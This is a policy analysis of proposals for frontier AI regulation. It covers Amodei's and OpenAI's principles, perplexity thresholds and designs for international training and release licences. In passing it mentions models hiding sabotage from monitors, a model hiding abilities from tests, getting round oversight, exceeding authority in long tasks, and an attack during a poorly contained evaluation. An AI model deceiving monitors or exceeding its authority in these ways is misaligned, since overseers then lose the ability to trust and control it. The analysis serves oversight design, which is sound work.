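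- **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed third parties would test models, and regulators could block a training run, internal use or release that posed an unacceptable risk.
- **Embedded evaluators.** Outside experts would work inside every frontier company with access similar to an employee's, much as supervisors do at banks.
- **A speed limit on self-improvement.** A much more capable model could not help build its successors for the first 60 to 90 days, except through safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait.
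- **Pacing.** An authority could block training or deployment if a model passed set capability thresholds without a matching improvement in safety.

The first principle would require more of Anthropic than its own framework, which requires no assessment of a model still in training. Anthropic has begun such assessments voluntarily, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), and has adopted a shorter wait of its own. But Diario TI reports that Amodei presents the company's voluntary measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. Anthropic's prospectus for its stock market listing, quoted by thezvi, also states that the call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines".

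A power to block differs from a licence in that a developer could proceed unless the regulator objected. The regulator would therefore have to learn about the plan and understand it in time to object. The mandatory assessments Amodei proposes would help if companies had to submit them early enough. If an assessment arrived on the first day of training, the regulator would have to try to stop a run that had already started.

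Amodei compares the 60 to 90 day wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The wait would give people time to study a model before it helped build the next one. He distinguishes such help from full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor with no human involvement. The wait alone would only delay full self-improvement, because on day 91 a company could hand the whole process to the model unless the agency had extended the wait or another rule required people to stay involved.

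The phrase "much more capable" would also need a careful definition. Suppose the wait applied to any model at least 20% better than the previous one, and a company released four versions internally, each 15% better than the last. None would have to wait, although the fourth would be about 1.75 times (1.15⁴) as good as the model the company started with. Measuring each new model against the last one that had completed a wait would prevent this.

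For the fifth principle, Amodei prefers capability thresholds to limits on computing power. He would have a qualified agency set the thresholds, but he proposes no values. The agency would take over a judgement that the companies have found difficult, but it would not have their financial stake in the outcome.

### OpenAI's shared limits

On the same day, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and Brockman, set out two principles for standards that all developers would share. First, there should be limits on how far AI surpasses people in intelligence, and these limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improved. Second, developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before crossing each successive capability threshold. Altman and Brockman argue that shared standards would stop cautious companies from losing out to less cautious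 ones.

They want the first threshold to focus on monitorability, or how well people can detect what a model is doing, because monitoring has become harder as models have improved. This fits OpenAI's incidents in July and September better than a test of dangerous knowledge would. OpenAI held Astra back because of its capabilities, but under this proposal a model could reach the limit before anyone identified a specific danger.

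OpenAI proposes measuring how capable a model is by combining perplexity with other evaluations. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts the next token in text it has not seen. Pachocki had made the case for it on November 22 in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. At each point in a test text, the evaluator records the probability *p* that the model gave to the token that came next. The log-perplexity is the average of −log *p* over all the tokens, so a lower score means better predictions.

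The scores are easier to understand as probabilities. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a log-perplexity of *L* means that the model gave the correct next token a typical probability of *e*⁻ᴸ (strictly, the geometric mean). The table converts scores that Pachocki published or forecast.

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
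| About 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5: fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4: useful step-by-step reasoning |
| About 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | Further major abilities, which he cannot predict |

Perplexity has practical advantages as a basis for a development threshold. Developers already track it during pre-training and can often forecast a run's final score from smaller runs, so a regulator could discuss a limit before the main run began and check the score as training went on. A limit on computing power could also be discussed beforehand, but it would miss gains from more efficient algorithms. According to thezvi in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, a METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, prefers perplexity for this reason.

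### What perplexity misses

Pachocki himself acknowledges that perplexity does not correspond to any task people care about and that it misses improvements made after pre-training, including the large gains from step-by-step reasoning. thezvi notes that OpenAI's scores hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Models improved greatly over that period, mostly through post-training. A limit just below GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all of that progress.

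Scores from different companies are also hard to compare because models divide text into tokens differently. A model that uses shorter tokens makes more predictions about the same text, and each prediction is usually easier. For example, a model that averages four bytes per token and scores 0.8 per token predicts the text as well as one that averages three bytes and scores 0.6, because both score 0.2 per byte. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, has therefore suggested that companies might need to report results per byte.

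Microsoft has shown that comparison is possible in at least one case. With OpenAI's permission, it tested its MAI-2 base model on OpenAI's evaluation set and reported a score of 0.819, close to the score of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. But both companies use the same tokenizer, and Microsoft has unusual access to the test data, which comes from OpenAI's internal code. Other developers would need a shared test set they could not train on.

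Companies' incentive to manipulate the score would also change. Today a company wants a low perplexity because it suggests a strong model. If a low score meant that training had to stop, the company might want its model to do worse on the test. It could, for example, leave out training data similar to the test set and add it later. Pachocki's notes illustrate how much the choice of training data can matter. He considers performance on code a poor guide to the general ability of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given what those models were trained on. A regulator could reduce the risk of manipulation by running several confidential tests on the base model.

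Another difficulty is that nobody knows the lowest achievable score. Some text is inherently unpredictable, so even a perfect model would not reach zero. If the minimum were 0.60, a fall from 0.76 to 0.68 would halve the remaining gap, from 0.16 to 0.08. If the minimum were 0.40, the same fall would close only about a fifth of the gap. Pachocki expects smaller improvements in the score to bring larger leaps in intelligence as models approach the minimum, so evenly spaced limits could become too loose just as the risks grew.

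Because of these problems, perplexity alone is a poor basis for deciding whether a model is safe. It could still trigger a fuller review, alongside capability tests that cover post-training. Ajeya Cotra of METR calls it a natural metric to track and wants other companies to publish their scores. Anthropic has said it prefers capability evaluations, but thezvi complains that Anthropic has not proposed a concrete alternative. He acknowledges that securities law may limit what the company can disclose until December 14, shortly after its stock market listing.

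### Where the pass mark would be

Pachocki wants an industry standard that specifies the first limit and what developers must achieve to go beyond it. His example is a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. He gives no value for the limit. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the proposal does not specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it.

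Altman and Brockman accept that applying OpenAI's proposed standards will require judgement, and Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). OpenAI has not yet defined a test that a developer could fail. It is reasonable to publish an idea before settling the numbers, especially when competitors have to agree on them. A useful next step would be to define success for a monitor, such as the share of deliberate sabotage attempts it must catch when the model is trying to hide them.

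Critics have attacked Anthropic, by contrast, for giving numbers. In October, TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) described Anthropic's confidential draft bill, which Politico had obtained. The bill would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reported that some critics called this autocratic and accused technology companies of dictating acceptable body counts. An Anthropic spokesperson said the draft contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on".

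The figures are less alarming than this criticism suggests. California's SB 53 uses the same ones to define catastrophic risk, and OpenAI's framework sets a much higher threshold for severe harm. Any law that lets a government stop a model only for serious dangers has to specify how serious they must be. But in SB 53 the figures help determine what a company must assess and report, while in Anthropic's draft they would limit when the government could intervene.

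Tech Times UK also reported that the draft limits government action to imminent risks. That condition could be a greater obstacle to a power over training than the death-toll threshold, because a model in training may be months away from harming anyone. Amodei's November principles use the broader test of unacceptable risk, which would suit such a power much better. Congress would need to know which test Anthropic now supports.

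### Incumbents and an unaccountable regulator

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that Amodei's plan would let established companies write the rules and then shut out newcomers, who cannot afford as many lawyers. According to Freedom Bunker, he also complains that Amodei writes for pages about aligning AI without discussing how to align the officials who could shut it down.

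Anthropic's draft bill gives some support to the first charge, since the company wrote proposed text for a law that would regulate it. Amodei's main answer is that the rules would apply only to frontier companies. This protects small companies, but one that grew to the frontier would have to pay the full cost of compliance from less revenue than its established competitors have. Licensed testers and shared technical standards could lower that cost.

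A common capability limit might help companies that are behind. If the first limit were a log-perplexity of 0.70, OpenAI's most advanced models would reach it soon, while Microsoft could keep improving from 0.819 and narrow the gap. The leaders would regain the advantage if they alone had the monitoring needed to go further, so a fair system would probably require them to share it.

Established companies could also use their influence to keep the rules weak, which would benefit them without excluding competitors. thezvi doubts that Amodei's required assessments and audits would have any effect unless the law specified who audits the companies and what happens when one fails. Amodei's answer is to add legal obligations without removing existing ones. A company that complied with the new law could still be liable for harm caused by its negligence. He also thinks a federal law should be "a floor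 rather than a ceiling" (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*), which would let states impose stricter rules if Congress accepted weak ones.

In discussing the regulator, Le Pogam overlooks part of what Amodei had written earlier in the year. *Policy on the AI Exponential* would limit the power to block releases to four specific dangers and require protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. It would also let private evaluators, authorised and inspected by the government, do the testing. These limits are sensible, but Amodei does not explain how a company could appeal or who would remove a biased official. The Commerce Department's order against Anthropic's models earlier in 2026 suggests that such safeguards are needed.

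Other critics think the proposal is too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently ban AI too powerful for people to control. Amodei replies that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, because its benefits are great, and because he believes companies can build it safely. thezvi wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant country. His answer would show whether his objection is mainly about enforcement or whether he would oppose a pause even under a treaty that bound China.

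Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, writes that Amodei's proposals have had a "chilly reception outside Anthropic". President Trump has argued for lighter rules by citing the risk of China catching up, but Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, thinks they could pass a bill but might still meet resistance from the White House.

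## Structuring an international licence with one approval or several

Amodei's principles would let regulators block a training run, internal use or a release, but they don't specify when a developer must apply or what it must show. States drafting an international licence would have to decide both.

### Four designs

In the simplest design, a developer obtains a single licence before training that also covers internal deployment and release. A two-stage licence requires a further approval before release, and a three-stage licence adds one before internal deployment. A standing licence applies to the company instead of to one model. The company keeps it as long as it meets conditions on security, containment and monitoring, but must stop at a hold point whenever a model reaches an agreed level of capability.

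| Design | What the developer submits | What the regulator can know at that moment | What the regulator can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single licence | Before training: planned computation, security, capability forecasts, and plans for testing, internal use and release | The state of the company's security and facilities; only forecasts about the model | The whole project |
| Two-stage licence | Before training: the training plan, security and containment. Before release: test results and evidence about safeguards | At release, how the finished model performs in tests and who will get access | Training; later, release or particular terms of release |
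| Three-stage licence | As for two stages, plus test results and a list of the systems the model will have access to before internal deployment | After training, what the model can do, but not yet how it behaves in months of real work | Also internal use, or the riskiest kinds of it |
| Standing licence | At the start: security, containment and monitoring across the company. At each hold point: test results and a safety case | The current state of the whole company and, at a hold point, what the latest checkpoint can do | Work beyond the hold point, or the licence itself if the company breaks its conditions |

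Under a single licence, the regulator makes its only decision when it has the least evidence. It could try to make up for this with conditions, such as a rule that the developer may release the model only if it refuses a set share of dangerous requests. If the developer decides whether the model meets the condition, the licence adds little to the EU's Code of Practice. If the regulator decides, that decision is effectively a second approval.

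A two-stage licence lets the regulator test the finished model but requires a careful definition of a training run. OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run of August 2026 was meant for future versions of Astra, a model that already existed. A licence covering only pre-training might not have required approval for that run, while one covering every post-training run might have required the company to apply many times a year. States could compromise by requiring approval for any run that exceeds an agreed amount of computation or gives a model significantly wider access to tools or networks.

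A three-stage licence also covers the months when staff can use a model but the public cannot. *Safety cases for frontier AI* counts applying a system to real-world tasks as deployment, so the developer could make much the same kind of argument for internal use as for release. The regulator would still have to decide which internal uses need approval. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet its legal duties, covers internally deployed models only "in some cases", for risks that arise when a model gets round oversight. The regulator could set a similar limit and focus on models that work on security systems or help train their successors.

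A standing licence suits dangers that no single model causes, such as a rapid acceleration of the company's research. The licence's hold points depend on the company testing at the right time and reporting the results honestly. Outside experts working within the company would make both easier to check. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei wants such evaluators to help assess training processes as well as finished models.

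### What earlier proposals say about the stages

*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) identifies deployment and development as two points at which a government could require a licence. It describes a deployment licence as more like those in other high-risk industries, but says this might not be enough, partly because a model could be stolen or used internally before release. Some models may also never be sold, because the developer uses them to create intellectual property that it sells in another form.

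The paper's examples of conditions for a development licence are modest: adequate security, a register of safety incidents, and a risk assessment before each new training run. It also notes that a government could license either the activity or the company, and a standing licence applies to the company.

*Certified Safe* (2024) proposes a much more detailed scheme, based mainly on the way the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies new types of aircraft. It covers models whose training will use more than 10²⁶ operations, the figure California later adopted. A model goes through five phases, from the first plans to use after release, and needs the regulator's approval to move from one to the next. The application for training has five parts:

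- full details of the model, its training data and its planned uses
- a timeline that shows how much computation each part of training will use
- forecasts of the model's performance at successive checkpoints, with margins of error
- safety measures strong enough for a model somewhat more capable than the forecast
- security for the data centres and everywhere else the developer stores the model or gives access to it

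The forecasts are the most original part. During training, the developer tests each checkpoint and compares the results with the forecast. If a result falls outside the margin, the developer has to revise its later forecasts and may need stronger safety and security measures. The regulator could pause the run in an extreme case, for example if the model matched the best existing models after a third of its training and still seemed likely to improve a lot. Developers would have good reason to forecast accurately, because forecasting too high would commit them to expensive safeguards they didn't need, and forecasting too low could lead to a pause.

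Comparing a model's benchmark scores with forecasts is a useful addition to a capability threshold, because an inspector can do it without first agreeing how dangerous the model is. But a dangerous model could match its forecasts exactly, so the regulator still has to judge whether the forecast abilities are acceptable. Forecasts of benchmark scores also provide little evidence about whether a model will stay within its authority.

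The proposals differ on which approval to introduce first. *Certified Safe* suggests that a regulator might begin with approval before release and add approval before training when models become more attractive to thieves. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) begins with training. Developers would first notify the government of planned runs, later submit a risk assessment or safety case, and might eventually need approval for particular runs. The paper compares this approval to permission for rocket launches and certain high-risk biological experiments.

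Requiring approval for release first gives the regulator better evidence about the model, but starting with training may be easier to verify across borders because large runs need large data centres. The leading companies now treat model theft as a serious threat, so there is a good case for approving security before training, whichever order states would have preferred in 2024.

Recent proposals pay more attention to internal use. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), from the American advocacy group ARI, would let the government go to court to halt development, internal deployment or external use if earlier measures failed to prevent a serious threat. It would also require developers to tell the government confidentially how far they had automated their own research. Amodei's principles cover the same three stages but give regulators the power to block.

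OpenAI asked Congress in September 2026 for "pre-deployment evaluation gates", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*. In a policy statement, OpenAI also promises to advocate compatible international approaches to deciding when and how to slow or stop development. Neither position amounts to support for a training licence, but in the second OpenAI accepts that states may need shared rules for development as well as release.

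### Which state would decide

International proposals give more detail on who would supervise developers than on the number of approvals. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) include certificates and licences among the ways an international organisation could monitor compliance. The monitoring methods they describe range from self-reporting by states to more intrusive inspections of large data centres, and they expect agreement to be harder to reach for more intrusive methods.

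*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an international organisation that would certify states, "not firms or AI projects". National regulators would supervise developers, and the organisation would check that each state's rules met a common standard. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* (Trager, Kreps and Harack) explains that certified states would ban imports of goods containing AI from uncertified states, and might also stop selling those states specialised chips. A few major states could therefore start the system and give others a commercial reason to join. The proposal excludes AI that states build for military or intelligence purposes.

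Under this arrangement, the common standard would set the number of approvals. That number would matter a great deal because the stages of a model's development and use can take place in different countries. A developer trains the model where its data centres are, uses it internally where its staff and systems are, and may release it to users everywhere.

Suppose state A hosts the data centres, while most of the users live in states B and C. State A gets the investment, but B and C bear much of the risk of misuse. A single licence from A would also decide whether the model could be released in B and C, based on evidence from before the model existed. If release needed a separate approval, B and C could take part in that decision, or agree to recognise A's decision if A applied an agreed test. They would have less influence over the risk of theft or escape during training, which could harm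 them just as much, so they would also need to trust A's training approval. The organisation that certified A would have to examine how A's inspectors checked security and containment, as well as whether A had a suitable law.

### Reactors

The United States has licensed nuclear reactors both in two steps and in one. Under the older, two-step system, a company first obtained a construction permit based on a preliminary safety analysis. It could complete the design while it built the plant, then apply for a separate operating licence with a final analysis. The regulator made its second decision after the company had spent most of the money.

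In 1989 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission added the option of a combined licence to build and operate a reactor. The Commission can approve a standard design and a site beforehand, so that the main arguments about safety come before construction. Companies can still choose the older route of separate approvals to build and to operate.

A company with a combined licence needs a further finding from the Commission before it can load fuel and operate its reactor. The licence lists inspections, tests and analyses, with criteria for passing each one, and the Commission has to find that the plant meets those criteria. Even the one-step system therefore has a hold point, which weakens it as a precedent for approving an AI model only once. The decision at the hold point is narrower than the original approval, because it mainly concerns whether the company built what the Commission approved.

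Such a narrow check is possible because engineers can specify a reactor in detail before they build it. A developer could specify its data centres, sandboxes and monitoring in much the same way. The regulator could approve these once, and later check only that they were in place and working. But nobody can specify in advance how a frontier model will behave after months of training, so the regulator would still have to conduct a full review before release.

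*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* notes that nuclear companies need safety cases both to build and to operate a plant. The International Atomic Energy Agency's licensing guidance covers a plant from the choice of site through design, construction, commissioning and operation to decommissioning. States can authorise each stage separately or combine several, and can set hold points within a stage.

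Reactor commissioning is a useful example for regulating internal deployment. Operators bring a new reactor up to full power in stages, testing it at each one, and the regulator can require them to get its consent before they go further. An AI regulator could similarly let a developer's staff use a new model first on copies of their code, then on live software, and only later on the systems that train the model's successor.

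### Medicines and other dangerous research

A company needs permission to test a new medicine on people, and later to sell it. According to *Certified Safe*, the review before trials can take up to 30 days in the United States. Researchers use the results of earlier trials to design later ones, so more people are exposed to the medicine as the evidence grows. Something similar happens when an AI developer gives a model to a few partners before releasing it to the public.

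The comparison works less well for training. An untested medicine endangers very few people outside the laboratory, but a model in training may be able to reach outside systems through a network. *Frontier AI Regulation* gives closer parallels. Experimental aircraft in the United States need a special certificate and fly under restrictions, because a test flight can kill people on the ground. Laboratories that hold certain dangerous pathogens or toxins must register with the government, follow handling rules, check staff for security risks and accept inspections, even if they never sell anything.

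American medicines law also shows why a regulator's deadline matters. In 1937 a liquid medicine containing a toxic solvent killed more than 100 people. Congress responded in 1938 by requiring evidence of safety, but gave the regulator only 60 days to refuse a new medicine. In 1962 it extended the deadline to 180 days and gave the regulator power over trials of effectiveness as well as safety.

An international licence could count a regulator's failure to respond as a refusal, at least for release and high-risk internal use. Developers would then gain nothing by sending evidence late. They would, however, need protection from a regulator that did not answer, such as the right to a decision, with reasons, by a fixed date and to a quick appeal.

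### The designs against three cases

The table tests the designs against three cases from OpenAI's record in 2026: the July attack on Hugging Face, the finding that Astra might be at the Critical level, and the behavioural faults in GPT-6.1 Astra. It assumes that developers report serious incidents under every design, but that the regulator otherwise has only the powers described above.

| Case | Single licence | Two-stage licence | Three-stage licence | Standing licence |
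|---|---|---|---|---|
| July attack during an evaluation | Probably missed; the regulator learns after the attack | Probably missed, with the same delay | Probably missed, unless approval for internal use also covers tests with network access | Possibly prevented by an inspection of containment and monitoring; otherwise the regulator learns after the attack |
| Astra, August 6 finding | Missed; no further decision is due | Caught before release, up to 28 days after the finding | Possibly caught earlier, at the review before internal use; otherwise as with two stages | Caught at a hold point, within about a day if the company reports at once |
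| GPT-6.1 Astra, faults found before its planned October release | Missed, unless OpenAI itself acts | Caught at the release review, before the public gets access | Possibly caught before internal use, if the tests include long tasks; otherwise at the release review | Probably missed at a hold point based on capability |

The July case is hard for all four designs because it began with one badly contained evaluation. A developer cannot list every evaluation in an application submitted months earlier, and the model lacked the Critical designation that might have triggered a hold point. The standing licence does somewhat better because its conditions apply every day, but an inspector would still have had to find the unmonitored job among many others before it went wrong.

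For Astra, the 28 days ran from OpenAI's conclusion on August 6 to the release on September 3. OpenAI restarted its largest reinforcement learning run on August 28. A regulator that first learned of Astra's abilities from the release application might have been too late to influence the restart. It would have had a say if the run had needed its own training approval, so the definition of a training run could matter as much here as the number of stages.

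To catch faults like those in GPT-6.1 Astra, states could give a standing licence a behavioural hold point, such as a limit on how often a model exceeds its authority in long tasks. They could also require approval for every release, whatever the model's capabilities.

None of the designs would reliably have caught all three problems. The standing licence works best for Astra, and a separate release approval works best for GPT-6.1. These are only three cases from one company, and they became known because something went wrong or might have, so they cannot show how often the same approvals would have delayed a harmless model.

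### One training run under each design

An invented example shows how long the reviews might take. A developer plans 90 days of pre-training, 60 days of reinforcement learning and 45 days of internal use, so without regulation it would release the model on day 195. On day 120, halfway through reinforcement learning, tests on a checkpoint show that the model can carry out serious cyberattacks without human help.

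The regulator takes 30 days to review a training plan or a release, 14 days to review internal deployment and 10 days at a hold point. The developer applies for approval to train 30 days before it wants to start, and for approval to release 30 days before the planned date, while staff are already using the model, so neither review delays the developer. For simplicity, the regulator approves every application.

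| Design | When the regulator learns of the ability | Internal use begins | Release | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single licence | No scheduled date | Day 150 | Day 195 | None |
| Two-stage licence | Day 165, in the release application | Day 150 | Day 195 | None |
| Three-stage licence | Day 150, in the application for internal deployment | Day 164 | Day 209 | 14 days |
| Standing licence | Day 120, at the hold point | Day 160 | Day 205 | 10 days |

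Under the two-stage licence, the regulator learns of the ability after 45 days, when staff have already been using the model for 15 days. The three-stage licence cuts the 45 days to 30 and prevents unapproved internal use, but adds a two-week delay. Under the standing licence, the regulator learns of the ability immediately, and training stops for 10 days. A licence that combined the hold point with all three approvals would delay release by 24 days, to day 219.

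The developer could shorten these delays by sending the regulator results from late checkpoints. If it sent them on day 140, the 14-day review would end on day 154, four days after training ended. The regulator would still have to confirm that the final model behaved like the checkpoints. Anthropic already keeps a new model away from research on its successors for 14 days, so a review of this length could also fit inside that period.

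The delay would be much longer if the developer's safeguards were not ready. If the developer needed 25 days to build them after the hold point was triggered, followed by the 10-day review, the standing licence would postpone release by 35 days. The developer could avoid 25 of those days by preparing its safeguards earlier.

### Rules that the companies wrote themselves

A licence that only enforced each company's framework would let developers decide how strict the law should be. *Certified Safe* proposes a reasonable division of work. During training, the regulator writes a list of requirements for release, and the developer proposes experiments to show that the model meets each one. After training, the developer runs the experiments and the regulator checks the results. A company's framework could still help the regulator understand how the company works, and states could borrow its better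 thresholds, but the company could not lower the standard by revising its framework.

The regulator would need enough expertise to write good requirements and recognise weak experiments. *Frontier AI Regulation* warns that a regulator without it is more likely to suffer capture, in which the industry gains too much influence over its regulator. The paper suggests relying on independent experts, rotating staff between roles, and making regulators wait before they take jobs with companies they supervised. These precautions are sensible, but the waiting period could make it harder to recruit from the small number of people who understand frontier training.

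### Thresholds that are hard to measure

Licence requirements in aviation can be precise. *Certified Safe* quotes one American rule requiring a two-engine airliner to be able to climb at a gradient of at least 1.2% at a certain point after take-off, and another requiring its emergency lights to work for at least 10 minutes after a crash landing. No comparable figure exists for how much help a model gives someone building a biological weapon.

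Aircraft regulators can also add special conditions when a design has unusual features. The Airbus A380, the largest passenger aircraft, had 32 special conditions. An AI regulator could combine common rules with extra ones for each model, although at first most of the rules might be extra ones.

Imperfect tests can still support a licence if the regulator allows for their errors. Suppose developers submit 20 models a year, of which two are dangerous, and a test flags 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. On average, it will flag 1.8 dangerous models and 1.8 safe ones a year. Since half of the flagged models will be safe, a flag should lead to a closer review rather than automatic refusal. The test will also miss a dangerous model once every five years on average.

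If a second approval used an independent, equally accurate test, the two together would miss one dangerous model in 50 years. But the number of safe models flagged at least once would rise from 1.8 to about 3.4 a year. Two tests of the same model are rarely independent, because a model that can hide an ability in one may be able to hide it in the other. More approvals therefore help most when each uses a different kind of evidence, such as inspections of containment before training and tests of behaviour before release.

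Vague rules can result in too little control or too much. Lawfare warns that poorly specified requirements for an AI licence could leave national security threats unaddressed. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* argues that a 2026 US executive order created compulsory pre-approval in practice, although it claimed to set up voluntary testing. It cites the government's decision to withdraw public access to Anthropic's Fable model and an apparent limit on who could use OpenAI's GPT-5.6. If governments are going to stop releases anyway, developers would be better off with published thresholds, even imprecise ones, than with none.

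### Delay and secrets

Freedom Bunker gives Amodei's estimate that American developers are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. In the invented example, the approvals' total delay of 24 days would use up about 13% of a six-month lead. If the licence also bound Chinese developers, they would face similar delays, so American developers would lose ground mainly to those in countries outside the agreement.

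The number of models could be a bigger problem than the length of one review. Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, 2026. If each review had taken 30 days, the regulator would have been reviewing several models from one company at the same time. Anthropic suggests that one analysis could cover a broad category of models, so that developers would not need a new one for every release. A regulator could approve a family of models under stated conditions on capability, access and safeguards, and fully review only the versions that fell outside them.

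Family approval is risky because a new version can behave worse than the one before it, as GPT-6.1 Astra shows. It would be safer if every version also had to pass a short set of behavioural tests. Review before training is less of a concern. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* notes that companies already plan a frontier run at length and check it internally, so much of the regulator's review could take place during that time.

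Secrecy is harder to deal with internationally than domestically. Ho and colleagues expect some states to worry that inspectors will pass their secrets to adversaries, and that other states will cheat secretly. They suggest information security rules and automated monitoring, which might let inspectors examine a training run closely without revealing how it works. They also warn that negotiations over verification are difficult and often fail, as they did for the Biological Weapons Convention.

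Several approvals might protect developers' secrets at least as well as one. The training application in *Certified Safe* includes the model's full architecture and training data, which competitors would want. A regulator that could decide only once would have good reason to ask for everything. With several approvals, it could ask for only the information it needed at each stage. Before training, it might ask mostly about security and containment. Before release, inspectors could test the model on the developer's own systems without copying its weights.

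Trager and colleagues' proposal could also limit how many people see the files, because national regulators would handle most of them. The international organisation would still need to inspect a sample of them to tell whether a government was approving its own country's developers too easily.

### Pressure to approve the release

Once a regulator has approved an expensive training run, it may find it hard to refuse the release. The developer will have spent the money with official permission, and a refusal might look like an admission that the first decision was wrong. American nuclear regulators faced similar pressure under the two-step system, when companies applied to operate plants they had almost finished building.

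Medicines are a more encouraging example, since roughly nine in ten that enter human trials never reach the market. Companies abandon many of them, so the figure overstates how often regulators refuse approval. A frontier training run is also closer to a reactor than to a medicine in that a smaller AI developer may depend entirely on one model, whereas large drug companies tend to have other products in development.

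A single licence removes this pressure only because it leaves no release decision to influence. Under the other designs, states could reduce the pressure by having different people make the two decisions. *Certified Safe* proposes giving one board authority over every approval, from training to final certification. The board would know the model well, but its members might be reluctant to reject a model they had allowed the company to build. A separate release panel could use the board's evidence without having an earlier decision of its own to defend. In an international system, the panel could also include members from states where many of the users live.

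The regulator should also set the main release tests before the results are known. *Certified Safe* proposes that the regulator and developer agree on them during training, but by then the developer may have seen how checkpoints perform. For familiar dangers, such as help with biological weapons, the training approval could state the tests and pass marks. The regulator could add more tests later if the model developed unexpected abilities.

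Letting the regulator approve part of a release would also help. It could then limit a model to selected partners or withhold its cyber functions, as OpenAI did with Astra, instead of choosing between a full launch and a total loss for the developer. The training approval should state clearly that it gives no right to release the model, so that investors know the risk before they pay for the training run.
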